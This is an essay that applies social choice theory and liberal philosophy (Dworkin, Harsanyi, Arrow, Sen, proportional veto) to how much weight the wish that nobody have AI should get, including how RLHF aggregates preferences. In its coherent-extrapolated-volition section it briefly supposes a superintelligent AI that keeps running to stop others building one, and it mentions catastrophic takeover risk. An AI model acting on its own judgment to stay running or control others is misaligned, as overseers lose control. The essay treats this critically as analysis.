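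Dworkin called this a form of double counting. In another of his examples, many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials satisfy that wish, Sarah's preferences count once through her and again through her admirers, and everyone else gets less. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preferences are counted twice, because the admirers have a preference of their own, and that ignoring it undercounts them. Dworkin later said that "double counting" only summarized his argument, which was that a theory based on giving everyone equal weight can't also require satisfying a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less.

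Chang accepts Dworkin's conclusion but not all of his reasoning. A utilitarian can consistently think a political view is false and still count the disappointment of people who hold it. But such a utilitarian becomes "in part, a political pollster" and has to support illiberal policies whenever enough people want them. Dworkin also excluded too much, because he would have ignored even personal choices that rest on moral beliefs. In Chang's example, if the satisfaction environmentalists find in recycling didn't count, a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would therefore count people's moral views about their own lives, but not those that would control someone else's.

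On this amended version, personal refusal counts in full even when the reasons for it are moral. An artist who avoids image generators out of loyalty to other artists is deciding how to do her own work. If the same loyalty makes her want nobody to use them, that wish is external. A developer's hope of bringing AI to all of humanity is external too, because it is also a preference about what other people get. Officials who use Dworkin's rule to set aside the wish that nobody have AI must also set aside the wish that everyone have it, and consider only what AI does for the people it affects.

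### Malice and "laundering"

The economist John Harsanyi excluded less than Dworkin did. He built his measure of social welfare from personal preferences, but he initially included people's concern for their families, friends and others. He left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help them hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

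The wish that nobody have AI is rarely malicious. Resentment may be harder to rule out, since a translator might hate seeing rivals prosper with AI. One test is whether he would still want them to lose AI if his own income were safe. If not, he is defending his livelihood. A parent who wants no AI because she worries about other people's children is not malicious, and her concern would count on Harsanyi's original view. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be left out, but the children's own interests would still count.

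The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He compared two ways to keep ugly preferences from producing ugly policies. A legal right can block the policy after officials add up what everyone wants, or officials can leave the preference out of the sum. Goodin preferred to leave it out, because officials who count a wish to humiliate people have already shown them disrespect, even if a right then blocks the policy. He also looked for grounds for exclusion within people's own preferences. For example, when smokers try to quit and fail, their attempts are better evidence of what they want than their smoking is.

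This reasoning also applies to people who use AI every day but wish it didn't exist. Their considered wish conflicts with their daily choice, and Goodin's approach gives officials a reason to count the wish and not to assume that using AI cancels it.

Goodin also thought that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. He cited observers of village meetings in Thailand who found that people voted differently on public works than they had said they would, as the good of the community came to matter more to them during the discussion. This is a problem for Dworkin's rule, because someone who puts self-interest aside and votes for what seems best for everyone may be expressing the kind of preference that Dworkin would ignore. Many people who want no AI would describe their view this way. Laundering is a good reason to remove spite from general refusal, but a sincere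 view about the common good isn't spite. It should at least be considered as an argument, even if the number of people who hold it doesn't add to its weight.

### When other people's AI affects the refuser

People often want others to stop using AI because that use takes work from them, exposes them to danger, or changes their children's schools and the culture they live in. These are effects on their own lives, so a rule that counts only personal preferences should count objections based on them.

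Dworkin's treatment of pornography leaves room for this reply. He argued that people have a right to use it in private, whatever their neighbours think of them. But he accepted that a ban could be justified if private use turned out to cause violent crime. He also accepted limits on public display, because people may care about what they see on the way to the shops and how it affects their own lives. He admitted that nobody could fully separate such motives from moral disapproval, so he allowed restrictions based on mixed motives only if they did no serious damage to the people they restricted. That could permit confining sales to certain areas, but not a complete ban. Labels on AI-generated pictures and a human clerk for people who want one would easily pass the same test, but a ban on all AI would need evidence of harm.

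Suppose that Mac Eoghain, the translator whose agency offered him post-editing at half pay, wanted nobody to use machine translation. If he stopped disapproving of it, the agency would still pay half. His wish therefore reflects a loss of his own, so it counts, but it doesn't necessarily prevail. The white applicant also had a personal stake in keeping black students out, and that was not a good reason for the law school to exclude them. Cheaper translation also helps customers, including people who could never have afforded a translator. Society might owe Mac Eoghain a share of those gains, or paid human work in public offices, without owing him a ban. If he had secure work of the kind he values and still wanted the ban, the rest of his wish would probably be external.

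Suppose a retired teacher hears that a stranger abroad spends his evenings talking to an AI companion. She finds this degrading and wants nobody to have one. She will never meet the stranger, nobody she knows uses a companion, and the system is too simple to endanger anyone. Dworkin's rule gives her wish no weight, which seems right, because the stranger should decide how to spend his own evenings. She may still be right that AI companions make people lonelier. Officials should judge that by the evidence of harm to users, not by how many people share her distaste.

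Deciding what counts as an effect is harder. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as one of a person's own "goods", and that on a broad enough definition every external preference becomes a personal one. The teacher could say that she wants to live in a world without AI companions and that her world has got worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a minority that they found "even the knowledge of its presence" very disagreeable. Their distress is real, but if it counted, enough prejudice could justify driving the minority out. So distress that comes only from disapproval can't count. One test is to imagine that the person no longer disapproved and ask whether anything in their life would still be worse. Of the translator and the teacher, only the translator would still be worse off.

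Effects on schools and culture are less clear. A parent whose child competes with classmates who use AI passes the test, as does an illustrator whose clients have switched to generated pictures. A reader who values novels written by people loses something if publishers stop printing them, but much less if other people read AI-written novels while human ones remain on sale. The case for counting a wish that nobody have AI is strongest when AI displaces something the person wants, though keeping that thing available may then be a better remedy than a ban.

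A wish not to die in a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI is clearly personal, and people can't protect themselves from that risk by not using AI. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks how much existential risk, such as human extinction, societies should accept in pursuit of advanced AI. It notes that the public has had little part in answering. Experts drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an influential statement from 2017, without broad public input.

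Not every imposed risk requires consent, though. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid almost everything people do. The complaint about advanced AI is stronger because the possible loss is much greater and the people who would bear it have had little say. But it applies only to systems that might cause a catastrophe, so it doesn't justify banning tools like spam filters.

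### Who has to justify what to whom?

A ban would force people to do without AI even if they want it. Many liberal philosophers hold that such coercion must be justified to the people coerced, an idea known as public justification. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises John Rawls's version, in which political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Gerald Gaus applied a similar demand to particular rules, holding that each person must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept a rule that others enforce on them.

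Gaus allowed people to accept the same rule for different reasons. One person might accept a ban on AI companions for children on religious grounds, and another because of research on loneliness. But if some people, after reasonable reflection, have more reason to prefer no rule to the proposed one, then the rule isn't justified to them. Users who don't think AI offends human dignity have no reason to accept a ban on that ground. If there is good evidence that a system could kill everyone, including its users, nearly all of them have a reason to accept a ban on it. A ban on a dangerous system is therefore much easier to justify than a ban on all AI, which a great many users would have good reason to reject.

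This appears to favour people who want AI, but only if nobody has to justify releasing it. Some uses of AI are themselves exercises of power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment from legitimacy, which depends on whether the public accepts that the power exercised over them is justified. Greater accuracy alone does not make a government agency's automated decisions legitimate. A prisoner whose parole depends on an AI system is already being coerced, and the state owes that prisoner a justification as much as it owes one to users whose AI it bans. The state will struggle to give one if nobody can understand how the system reached its decision.

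Danger to bystanders also puts the burden of justification on whoever creates the danger. A person who wants to store explosives in a block of flats needs permission first, and the neighbours don't have to prove that the building will blow up. Similarly, if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, its developers owe a justification to everyone they endanger, including people who will never use the system. A translation app is different, because businesses don't normally need their competitors' consent to offer something cheaper. Mac Eoghain can ask for help with what he has lost, but public justification doesn't give him a veto.

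### Correcting refusal for ignorance

Some people refuse AI because they have the facts wrong. Harsanyi would not have counted such preferences as they stand. He distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in their behaviour, from the "true" preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that correcting preferences in this way makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Whoever decides which choices are too rash or emotional to count gains power over everyone else. Harsanyi's safeguard was that people should be likely to approve of the correction once they knew about their mistake. For a living person, the obvious way to find out is to explain the mistake and ask again.

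Better information will not always make people less likely to refuse AI. The warning about students' reasoning made parents more likely to want AI kept from all students, and studies of refusal have found people who understand AI and still don't want it. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, notes that a person can be fully informed and reason well in pursuit of almost any aim.

Gabriel also warns that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want little. Similarly, many people think they couldn't easily avoid AI, so some who say they don't mind it may have stopped considering the alternative. If officials correct for ignorance in refusers' preferences, they should also correct for resignation in the preferences of people who accept AI.

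The most ambitious proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2004. Baum (2020) explains in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that Yudkowsky designed it for a superintelligent AI that could take over the world. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Its makers would not choose its values. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

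Suppose the AI found that people would, after this learning and thinking, want no such AI. The obvious response would be to shut down, but if people also wanted nobody else to build one, the AI might have to keep running to prevent it. Refusers would then live with an AI that stopped others from being built. In either case, people would have had to build the AI, and accept the danger of doing so, to learn that they would have rejected it. If their wishes did not agree, the AI would have no instructions on the question, and refusers would have lost by default because it would already exist.

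Extrapolation can also discard the values behind a person's refusal of AI. Baum describes its aim as finding the views that people would hold if they were as smart as the superintelligence. Some people refuse AI because they value human limits and the slow work of learning a craft or a religious text. A vastly more intelligent version of such a person might no longer care about these things, just as adults lose interest in childhood games. That wouldn't show that the person was mistaken, and it's not obvious why the imagined version should decide for the real one.

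Baum argues that designers have to decide in advance whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, so they can't leave all these questions to the AI. Each decision gives designers a chance to dismiss a refusal by reinterpreting it. A company could claim that refusers would welcome its product if they understood it, and nobody could check that claim. A safer rule would be to correct a refusal only for specific factual errors, tell the person what those errors are, and accept the answer they then give. The same rule should apply to people who want AI.

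### Looking for agreement instead of adding up preferences

Gabriel thinks AI developers should look for principles that people can accept for their own reasons despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to find the one true morality or simply satisfy everyone's preferences. Like Dworkin, he worries that automatically counting preferences about other people's conduct could restrict those people's freedom. Human rights are one possible source of shared principles, since people from many traditions support them on different grounds. Gabriel is cautious about existing AI ethics codes because companies produced more of them than any other source did, and large parts of the world had little role in writing them.

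Another approach uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and would probably want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and could even require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

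Gabriel asks which principles people would choose to regulate AI, not whether they would choose to have it at all, but the veil of ignorance could be applied to that question too. Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether they will be a patient, a translator or a person who wants no AI around them. They would probably reject a ban on useful, low-risk systems, because losing a treatment is worse than living near people who use chatbots. But they would have good reason to insist on human alternatives in important services, in case they turned out to be someone who refuses to use AI. They might also choose to forbid a system that could kill everyone, since no position in society would protect them from it.

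*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more directly against combining people's preferences into a single target for AI. Stated preferences may not reflect what is good for people or morally acceptable, and people may have an incentive to misreport them. People also form their preferences from reasons and values, which are lost when a preference is reduced to a number. The paper proposes aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, that everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on.

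Negotiation suits refusers in one important way, because it can take account of their different reasons for wanting no AI. A translator who fears poverty and a rabbi who thinks study should take effort may both want no AI but would accept different remedies. The parties could also agree that some roles, such as deciding on parole, should stay with people. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write about norms that "each system should abide by", which assumes that there will be a system. The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the company can release its product anyway, it has little reason to offer refusers much. If release requires agreement, a few refusers could block something that would help many people. An agreement-based approach therefore needs a fair fallback, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal does not by itself supply.

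### People who would die without AI

The strongest objection to general refusal comes from people who need AI-assisted medicine. A patient's wish to live is personal and about as strong as any preference can be. A wish for a culture without AI seems slight by comparison, even if it is sincere and counts in full. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that human rights law gives the objection some support. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, encourages states to use effective AI to improve health and protect the right to life. But the paper also treats the right to life as the starting point for regulating AI that could threaten human existence. The right therefore supports both patients who need AI and people who fear that it could kill them.

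Refusers can reply that someone can want no AI in art, hiring or friendship and still accept a system that finds tumours. This answers most of the objection, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that they don't want a world entirely without AI. A medical exemption may also be hard to keep narrow, because a general-purpose model that helps chemists find drugs can also translate documents, and commercial uses help pay for its development. Restricting the other uses could therefore slow medical progress, and refusers should count that as a disadvantage of what they want.

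Lives may also be at stake on both sides. Suppose a general-purpose system would save 100,000 lives a year, so that delaying it by ten years would lead to a million more deaths. If developing it now also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected loss among people alive today would be about eight million. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,000. If delay removed the risk, it would save lives on balance in the first case and lose them in the second. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with any confidence. The calculation shows that patients' needs don't settle the argument about the most powerful systems. It doesn't support banning a tool that only reads scans, because such a tool poses no risk of that kind.

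A refuser might add that failing to develop a treatment is less serious than killing someone. This argument has some merit, and may partly explain why people accept slow drug trials, but it is less convincing once the treatment exists. A law that takes a working diagnostic tool away from a patient who wants it does more than fail to help. A competent adult may refuse an AI diagnosis and accept the consequences, but this gives them no authority to refuse one for a neighbour. When medical AI endangers nobody else, the patient's claim to use it seems decisive.

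### The defensible positions

The following positions all have serious arguments behind them. They agree that a person's wish not to use AI deserves respect, but disagree about how much a wish that nobody have it should count.

| Position | General refusal because of effects on the refuser | General refusal without such effects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every preference, as Hart's objection suggests | Counts | Counts according to its strength | A large enough majority could ban whatever it dislikes |
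| Count only preferences about one's own life, as Chang proposes | Counts, but others' losses may outweigh it | Doesn't count | The boundary is unclear, especially for culture |
| Require a justification to everyone coerced or endangered | Supports limits that users also have reason to accept | Can't justify coercing users who don't share the view | People disagree about when releasing AI needs a justification |
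| Count what people would want if better informed | Counts if it survives correction | Counts if it survives correction | Whoever makes the corrections can explain refusal away |
| Negotiate norms, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose | Gives a reason for protections or for keeping a role human | Gives an argument that others may reject | The result depends on what happens without agreement |

The best starting point seems to be counting only people's preferences about their own lives, provided that lost work and imposed danger count as part of those lives and that the rule also excludes the wish for everyone to have AI. It is also useful to require a government that uses AI on people, or a developer that endangers them, to justify doing so. Two people who sign the same petition for a ban may then deserve different weight, because one has lost a livelihood and the other dislikes strangers'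 use of AI. Officials can't tell them apart by counting signatures, so they would have to ask people why they want no AI and what would change for them without it.

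## What happens when "no AI" is added to the options people rank?

Officials could count the preference for no AI by letting people rank "no AI" alongside the available AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues suggest, in a closing list of possible uses, that social choice theory could help determine "which systems we build in the first place", but they don't work out how. Difficulties arise even in a small example.

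Suppose a public office is considering an AI helpline. System A answers every call itself. System B costs more but passes callers to a person on request. The no-AI option, "none", keeps the present staff. A hundred people rank the three options.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | None |
| 25 | B | A | None |
| 35 | None | B | A |

The office can't safely ignore "none" or the people who want it, even though the option loses 65 to 35 against either system. Baum's three decisions help to show why. The office has to decide whose views to count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

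### Who gets asked

If the office asks only the 65 people who would accept an AI helpline, A beats B by 40 to 25. If it asks all 100 to choose between A and B, the 35 refusers choose B, which wins by 60 to 40. Counting the refusers changes which system the office builds, even though they can't stop it from building one. A developer who listens only to willing users may misjudge both whether the public wants a system and how the public wants it to behave.

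The usual argument for asking refusers is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Baum compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation" and gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. Passengers may prefer to go fast, while everyone else would benefit from a slower car that pollutes less. If the car learns only from passengers, other people's preferences have no effect on how it drives.

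Many researchers accept some version of this principle. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish "direct alignment", in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from "social alignment", which takes account of everyone the system affects. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an approach in which people affected only indirectly by a system could help set its limits. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that profoundly affect them. None of these accounts requires a person to use AI in order to be included. Gabriel's wording is less clear. He wants to include "all who are willing to cooperate in this venture", which covers refusers if the venture is finding fair principles for AI, but perhaps not if it is building AI.

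The principle is hard to apply because whether the helpline affects its present staff depends on which option wins, so the office would have to include everyone whom any option might affect. The principle also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, though a staff member who could lose a job has much more at stake than someone who calls once a year. And people who are connected to a system only by their disapproval of it have no say under the principle, such as the retired teacher who dislikes a stranger's AI companion.

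Someone also has to decide who is affected before anyone can vote. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, AI developers and their existing users now largely decide whether refusers get a say. A system that learns from every interaction makes the imbalance worse, because it gives heavy users the most influence and people who stay away none. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned to speak offensively because a vocal minority kept teaching it to.

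Future generations can't vote on AI either, so someone would have to vote on their behalf and guess whether they would be glad to have it. Baum also considers giving standing to AI systems that are sophisticated enough to deserve it. Because people can copy AI systems in huge numbers, such systems could easily outvote humanity, including the people who didn't want them built.

### Why surveys offer "none of these"

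Survey designers have long known that people may want none of the options on a list. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between invented packages, such as two health programmes that differ in cost and results, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, explain that people who want neither package but have to choose one tend to pick at random or take the safest-looking one, so their answers suggest preferences they don't have.

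A "none" option also shows how many people would turn down everything on offer. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* recommends including one because many people decline screening in real life. Without it, a clinic can use the survey to choose between two screening programmes but not to predict how many people will come.

Veldwijk and colleagues gave 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes nine choices between two lifestyle programmes, and the same nine choices with "none" added. Just over a fifth of the patients chose "none" every time. Adding the option didn't change the relative importance of the programmes' features, though it did change how much patients would pay for one feature, the exercise schedule. The forced choices were therefore a fair guide to which programme was better, but they hid the people who wanted neither.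 Comparisons of AI answers can likewise hide people who want no AI.

But some people choose "none" to avoid a difficult choice, not because they want none of the options. Patients with less education chose "none" more often, as did patients who saw the option in the first half of the questionnaire. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest a "dual response" format, which *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used with health care organisations. Respondents first chose between two ways of assessing apps, then said whether they would recommend their choice or no assessment.

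The helpline office could do the same. It would first learn that people prefer B to A by 60 to 40, and then that 35 of them would rather have neither. This would reveal the refusers' full ranking, but the office would still have to ask the 40 people who chose A whether they also prefer B to "none".

A survey would also have to explain what "none" means. A patient who turns down a lifestyle programme leaves it available to others, but on the helpline ballot "none" means that nobody gets an AI helpline. Someone might want "none for me" and be happy to let other callers use A. A survey that offers only one kind of "none" would mix up personal and general refusal.

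The closest thing to "none" in widely used data on AI answers is probably the "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can also choose either answer or call it a tie. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17% of the votes were "both are bad". In fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

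Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please as better models appeared. Someone who presses the button is rejecting two answers and probably wants a better one, so these votes aren't refusals of AI. People who want no AI are also unlikely to spend time on such a website. But the study suggests a problem for anyone who tracks the share of people choosing "none" over time, because it could rise or fall as people get used to something different, even if the product stays the same.

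What officials find can also depend on how they measure preferences. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would learn to speed, while one that learned from her views on how she should drive would learn to save energy. Similarly, if people use AI every day but wish it didn't exist, officials would count them as wanting AI if they looked at usage and as not wanting it if they looked at ballots.

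### How training combines people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also combines people's preferences, although developers seldom describe it as a vote. When people disagree about which answer is better, the reward model has to combine their judgments into a single score for each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealised case, these scores rank answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count.

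In an election with three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for every voter who ranks it first, one for every voter who ranks it second and none for a last place. An equivalent method is to ask how often people prefer the option to one of the others chosen at random. For answers to a prompt, Halpern and colleagues define

Borda(y) = E[P(y over y′)]

Here y is the answer being scored, y′ is an answer drawn at random from those used for comparison, and P(y over y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′. E means the average over the draws. If 60% of people prefer an answer to one rival and 70% prefer it to another, and each rival is equally likely to be drawn, the answer scores 65%.

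The proof is short. The reward model predicts each share from the difference between two scores, r(y) − r(y′). Training adjusts the scores until, for every answer, the average predicted share equals the average actual share:

Borda(y) = E[1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))]

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

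The result assumes that developers know the true share for every pair and that each answer can have its own score. In practice, developers see relatively few comparisons and use one model to score all answers, so the match is only approximate. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model can score an answer below one that everyone considers worse.

For people who want no AI, the more important limit is that a language model writes all the answers from which y′ is chosen, so "no system" is never among them. Even an answer that declines to help comes from a system somebody built. Borda scores tend to favour compromises that many people can accept, which could help refusers if the set included "none" or a second-best option. Without those options, the scores can only help to choose between the model's answers.

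### Three options and several winners

If the helpline office puts "none" on the ballot, the winner depends on how it counts the votes. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so A wins with 40 against 35 for "none" and 25 for B. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. This eliminates B, its 25 votes move to A, and A beats "none" by 65 to 35.

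B wins under the Borda count with 125 points (40 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 35 × 1), against 105 for A (40 × 2 + 25 × 1) and 70 for "none" (35 × 2). B also wins if the office compares the options two at a time, beating A by 60 to 40 and "none" by 65 to 35.

Plurality and instant runoff treat the refusers badly. If the ballot had offered only A and B, they would have voted for B and it would have won. When "none" is added and they honestly rank it first, A wins, which they like least. Under instant runoff, only six of the 35 need to rank B first instead to change the result. "None" then has 29 first choices and B has 31, so "none" is eliminated, its votes move to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. An office that used either method could therefore undercount refusers, because some of them would do better by hiding their refusal.

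The Borda count has a different weakness. Suppose the supplier of A also offers A2, which is identical except for a slightly more irritating recorded greeting, so everyone ranks it just below A. There are now four options, so a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one.

| Option | Borda points with three options | Borda points after adding A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 205 |
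| B | 125 | 185 |
| None | 70 | 105 |
| A2 | – | 105 |

A now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about either. A gains 100 points because all 100 people prefer it to A2, while B gains only 60 because 60 people prefer it to A2. The switch depends on everyone noticing that A2 is a little worse than A. If people were split evenly between A and A2, each would get 155 points and B would still win with 185.

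Supporters of "none" could use the same trick. If the ballot listed three versions of "none", and everyone ranked them next to each other and in the same order, the highest-ranked version would get 270 points, B would get 255 and A 235. "None" would win even though 65 of the 100 people prefer both systems to it. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has a lot of influence over the result of a Borda count.

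Social choice theorists call such near-copies clones. They are a practical problem for AI because a language model can easily write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others resemble it. The correction requires measuring how similar two answers are, and it's hard to say how similar "no helpline" is to anything a helpline might say. Different versions of "none" also might not be clones, since "not yet" and "never" differ for someone who wants safer AI but are much the same for someone who wants a helpline this year.

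### Why no voting method solves this

A better voting method can avoid some of these problems but not all of them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, the only method of combining rankings that meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always becomes the group's. The method must produce a consistent ranking for the group whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must also depend only on how people rank those two, not on their opinion of some third option.

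With only A and B, majority voting easily meets the conditions, but problems can arise once the office adds "none". Adding it changed the winner from B to A under plurality voting, and adding A2 did the same under Borda. Both methods therefore violate the last condition. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a method that avoids dictators and similar concentrations of power has to relax this condition and let opinions about other options have some effect on the result.

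Comparing options two at a time can also fail to produce a winner. Baum gives the example of three people who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another even though each person's ranking is consistent. In the helpline example, B beats both of the other options, but real rankings might not produce such a winner.

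Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves similar impossibility results for alignment, where developers see only a sample of people's views on a sample of questions. Qiu also finds that majority voting comes close to the best available result when every question has two possible answers and the sample is large enough. But if an office asks only two-answer questions, their order can matter. Asking "Do you want an AI helpline?" and then "A or B?" would produce B, as long as the office lets refusers answer the second question too.

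Arrow's theorem does not justify leaving "none" off the ballot. Any ballot with three systems faces the same problem, and a ballot with only A and B avoids it by omitting an option that 35 people prefer.

### A refuser, an enthusiast and one subscription

The economist Amartya Sen found another conflict in 1970, between individual freedom and unanimous agreement. His example involved two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it works as well with AI. A refuser and an enthusiast share an office that could buy one subscription to an AI companion. The three options are that nobody uses it, the refuser uses it, or the enthusiast uses it.

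The refuser would most like nobody to use the AI. If somebody must, she would rather use it herself, since she would hardly open it while the enthusiast might become dependent on it. The enthusiast would most like the refuser to use it, because he thinks it would change her mind. His second choice is to use it himself, and his last is for nobody to use it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
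|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Nobody uses it | Refuser uses it | Enthusiast uses it |
| Enthusiast | Refuser uses it | Enthusiast uses it | Nobody uses it |

Suppose each of them may decide about their own use. The refuser then decides between "nobody uses it" and "refuser uses it", and she prefers that nobody use it. The enthusiast decides between "nobody uses it" and "enthusiast uses it", and he prefers to use it. For the remaining pair, both prefer "refuser uses it" to "enthusiast uses it".

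Under these rules, "nobody" is better than "refuser", "refuser" is better than "enthusiast", and "enthusiast" is better than "nobody". Whichever outcome the office picks, another is better by a rule that seemed hard to reject. Sen showed that no method can always respect both unanimous preferences and even this small amount of personal freedom.

The conflict arises because both people care about what the other does. If the office set those preferences aside, as some philosophers who distinguish personal from external preferences would, their unanimous preference would no longer count. The enthusiast would use the companion and the refuser would not. That seems right, even though both would have preferred the reverse. They could also make a deal in which the refuser uses it so that the enthusiast doesn't, but it would be hard to enforce and would leave a person who wants no AI using it.

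Sen's paradox is less of a problem for the helpline. Using AI to answer an office's phones affects everyone who calls, so no caller has a right to decide it alone, whereas the choice to open a companion app is plausibly one person's own business.

### How much weight should a minority get?

The office could still choose B and tell the 35 refusers that they lost fairly. Whether that is good enough depends on how much protection a minority should have. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different ways of weighting people's views reflect different moral priorities, so an office can't pick one on technical grounds alone. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the moral choices, often to where they are harder to see.

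| Rule | Result for the helpline | Who gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | B | The larger side in each comparison | The same minority may lose every time |
| Two-thirds needed to build | No system, since only 65 prefer either one to "none" | People who like things as they are | The result depends on the default |
| Veto for each person | No system | Anyone who objects | One person can block what everyone else needs |
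| Strength of preference | No system, if refusers care enough | People with the most at stake | People may exaggerate |
| Proportional shares | Some callers get AI and others get staff | Every sizeable group | Some decisions can't be shared out |

A two-thirds rule favours refusers only if "no system" is what happens when a vote fails. If the office had already installed A and needed a two-thirds vote to remove it, the rule would favour keeping A. Companies can usually release a product without a vote, so requiring a supermajority to stop them would make refusal harder than requiring an ordinary majority.

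The main problem with an individual veto is that it gives refusers everything they want. In a large population, somebody will object to almost anything, including a system that finds tumours, and that one refuser would outweigh everyone who wants the system. A veto is more reasonable when it covers only the objector's own treatment, but then it protects only personal refusal and some refusals of exposure, not general refusal.

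Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look for a rule between a majority and a veto. They ask which options society should consent to, and allow the answer "none". "No AI" can then be the outcome without winning an election, if no system gets enough approval. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as approval by half or two-thirds of people. It applies to each system separately, so adding A2 can't affect A's chances. But it counts mild complaints from scattered individuals the same as strong objections from a united minority.

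To protect such minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule called the proportional veto core. A group may block a share of the options that matches its share of the population. More exactly, a group S out of n people blocks an option if none of its members approve of it and

share of options that everyone in S prefers to it > 1 − |S|/n

where |S| is the number of people in the group. Suppose the 35 refusers approve of neither system, while the other 65 people approve of both but not of "none". For the refusers, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They all prefer two of the three options, "none" and B, to A. Two-thirds is more than 0.65, so they can block A. They prefer only one option to B, so they can't block B. The other 65 people can block "none", which leaves B.

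This result seems fair for a group of that size, but it again depends on the list of options. If the supplier adds A2, the refusers can block A2 but no longer A, because they now prefer only two of the four options to A. If the office leaves "none" off the list, they can't block anything. Dong and colleagues also propose a version that compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve of the option. Under that rule, the 35 refusers could still block both A and A2, since only 65 people approve of them. But if the supplier added a third version of A, the refusers could no longer block A.

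Dong and colleagues tried these rules on 319 sets of AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 sets, a simple majority threshold accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. In 52 sets, the proportional rule accepted an answer that most people disapproved of. The version based on approval had neither problem. People were judging answers, not whether to have AI, so the study doesn't show how the rules would perform on that question.

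Weighting people by how strongly they feel might seem fairer than counting everyone equally. Under that weighting, if each of the 65 people gains 1 from having B instead of "none", then "none" should win when each of the 35 refusers loses more than 65/35, or about 1.86.

It is very difficult to find out how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person could be enough under some assumptions, and response times may also help. But if people know that strong feelings count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Scoring it 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median removes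 this incentive, but it also removes most of the extra influence that strong feelings were supposed to have.

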